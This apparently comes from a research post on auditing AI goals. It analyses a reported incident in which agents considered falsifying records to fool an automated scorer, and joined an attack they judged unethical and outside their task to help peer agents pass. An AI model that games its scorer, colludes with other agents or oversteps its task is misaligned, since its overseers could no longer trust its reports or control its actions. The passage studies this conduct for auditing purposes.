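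Several published lists of goals contain something close to this. Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seekers are a close match, since a passing score is a natural stand-in for reward. Kokotajlo's list includes both reward and knowledge. Cotra's sycophants are a poorer match, because they want people's approval. When the Hugging Face agents considered falsifying their records, the reasoning Wijk and colleagues saw was always about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. The closest of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench is cheating on impossible programming problems.

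None of these entries covers everything the agents did. Some agents took part in experiments likely to ruin their own scores because the results would help the others. An agent that wanted only its own reward would have refused. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Predicting this would require listing a goal such as "help other agents get a passing score", which is easy to add now but isn't an obvious candidate beforehand.

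Even an auditor who had correctly identified the agents' goal would have needed to know what the agents believed. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers the test asked for, but they kept going because they wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. Without that false belief, an auditor would have expected agents with the same goal to submit their answers and stop.

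The incident is also hard to fit into the online protocol, because copies of one system running at the same time can all make the same mistake before anyone corrects the first. If 700 copies act between corrections, each halving of the version space may take 700 mistakes instead of one. The limit of 19 wrong forecasts for a list of a million goals then becomes 13,300.
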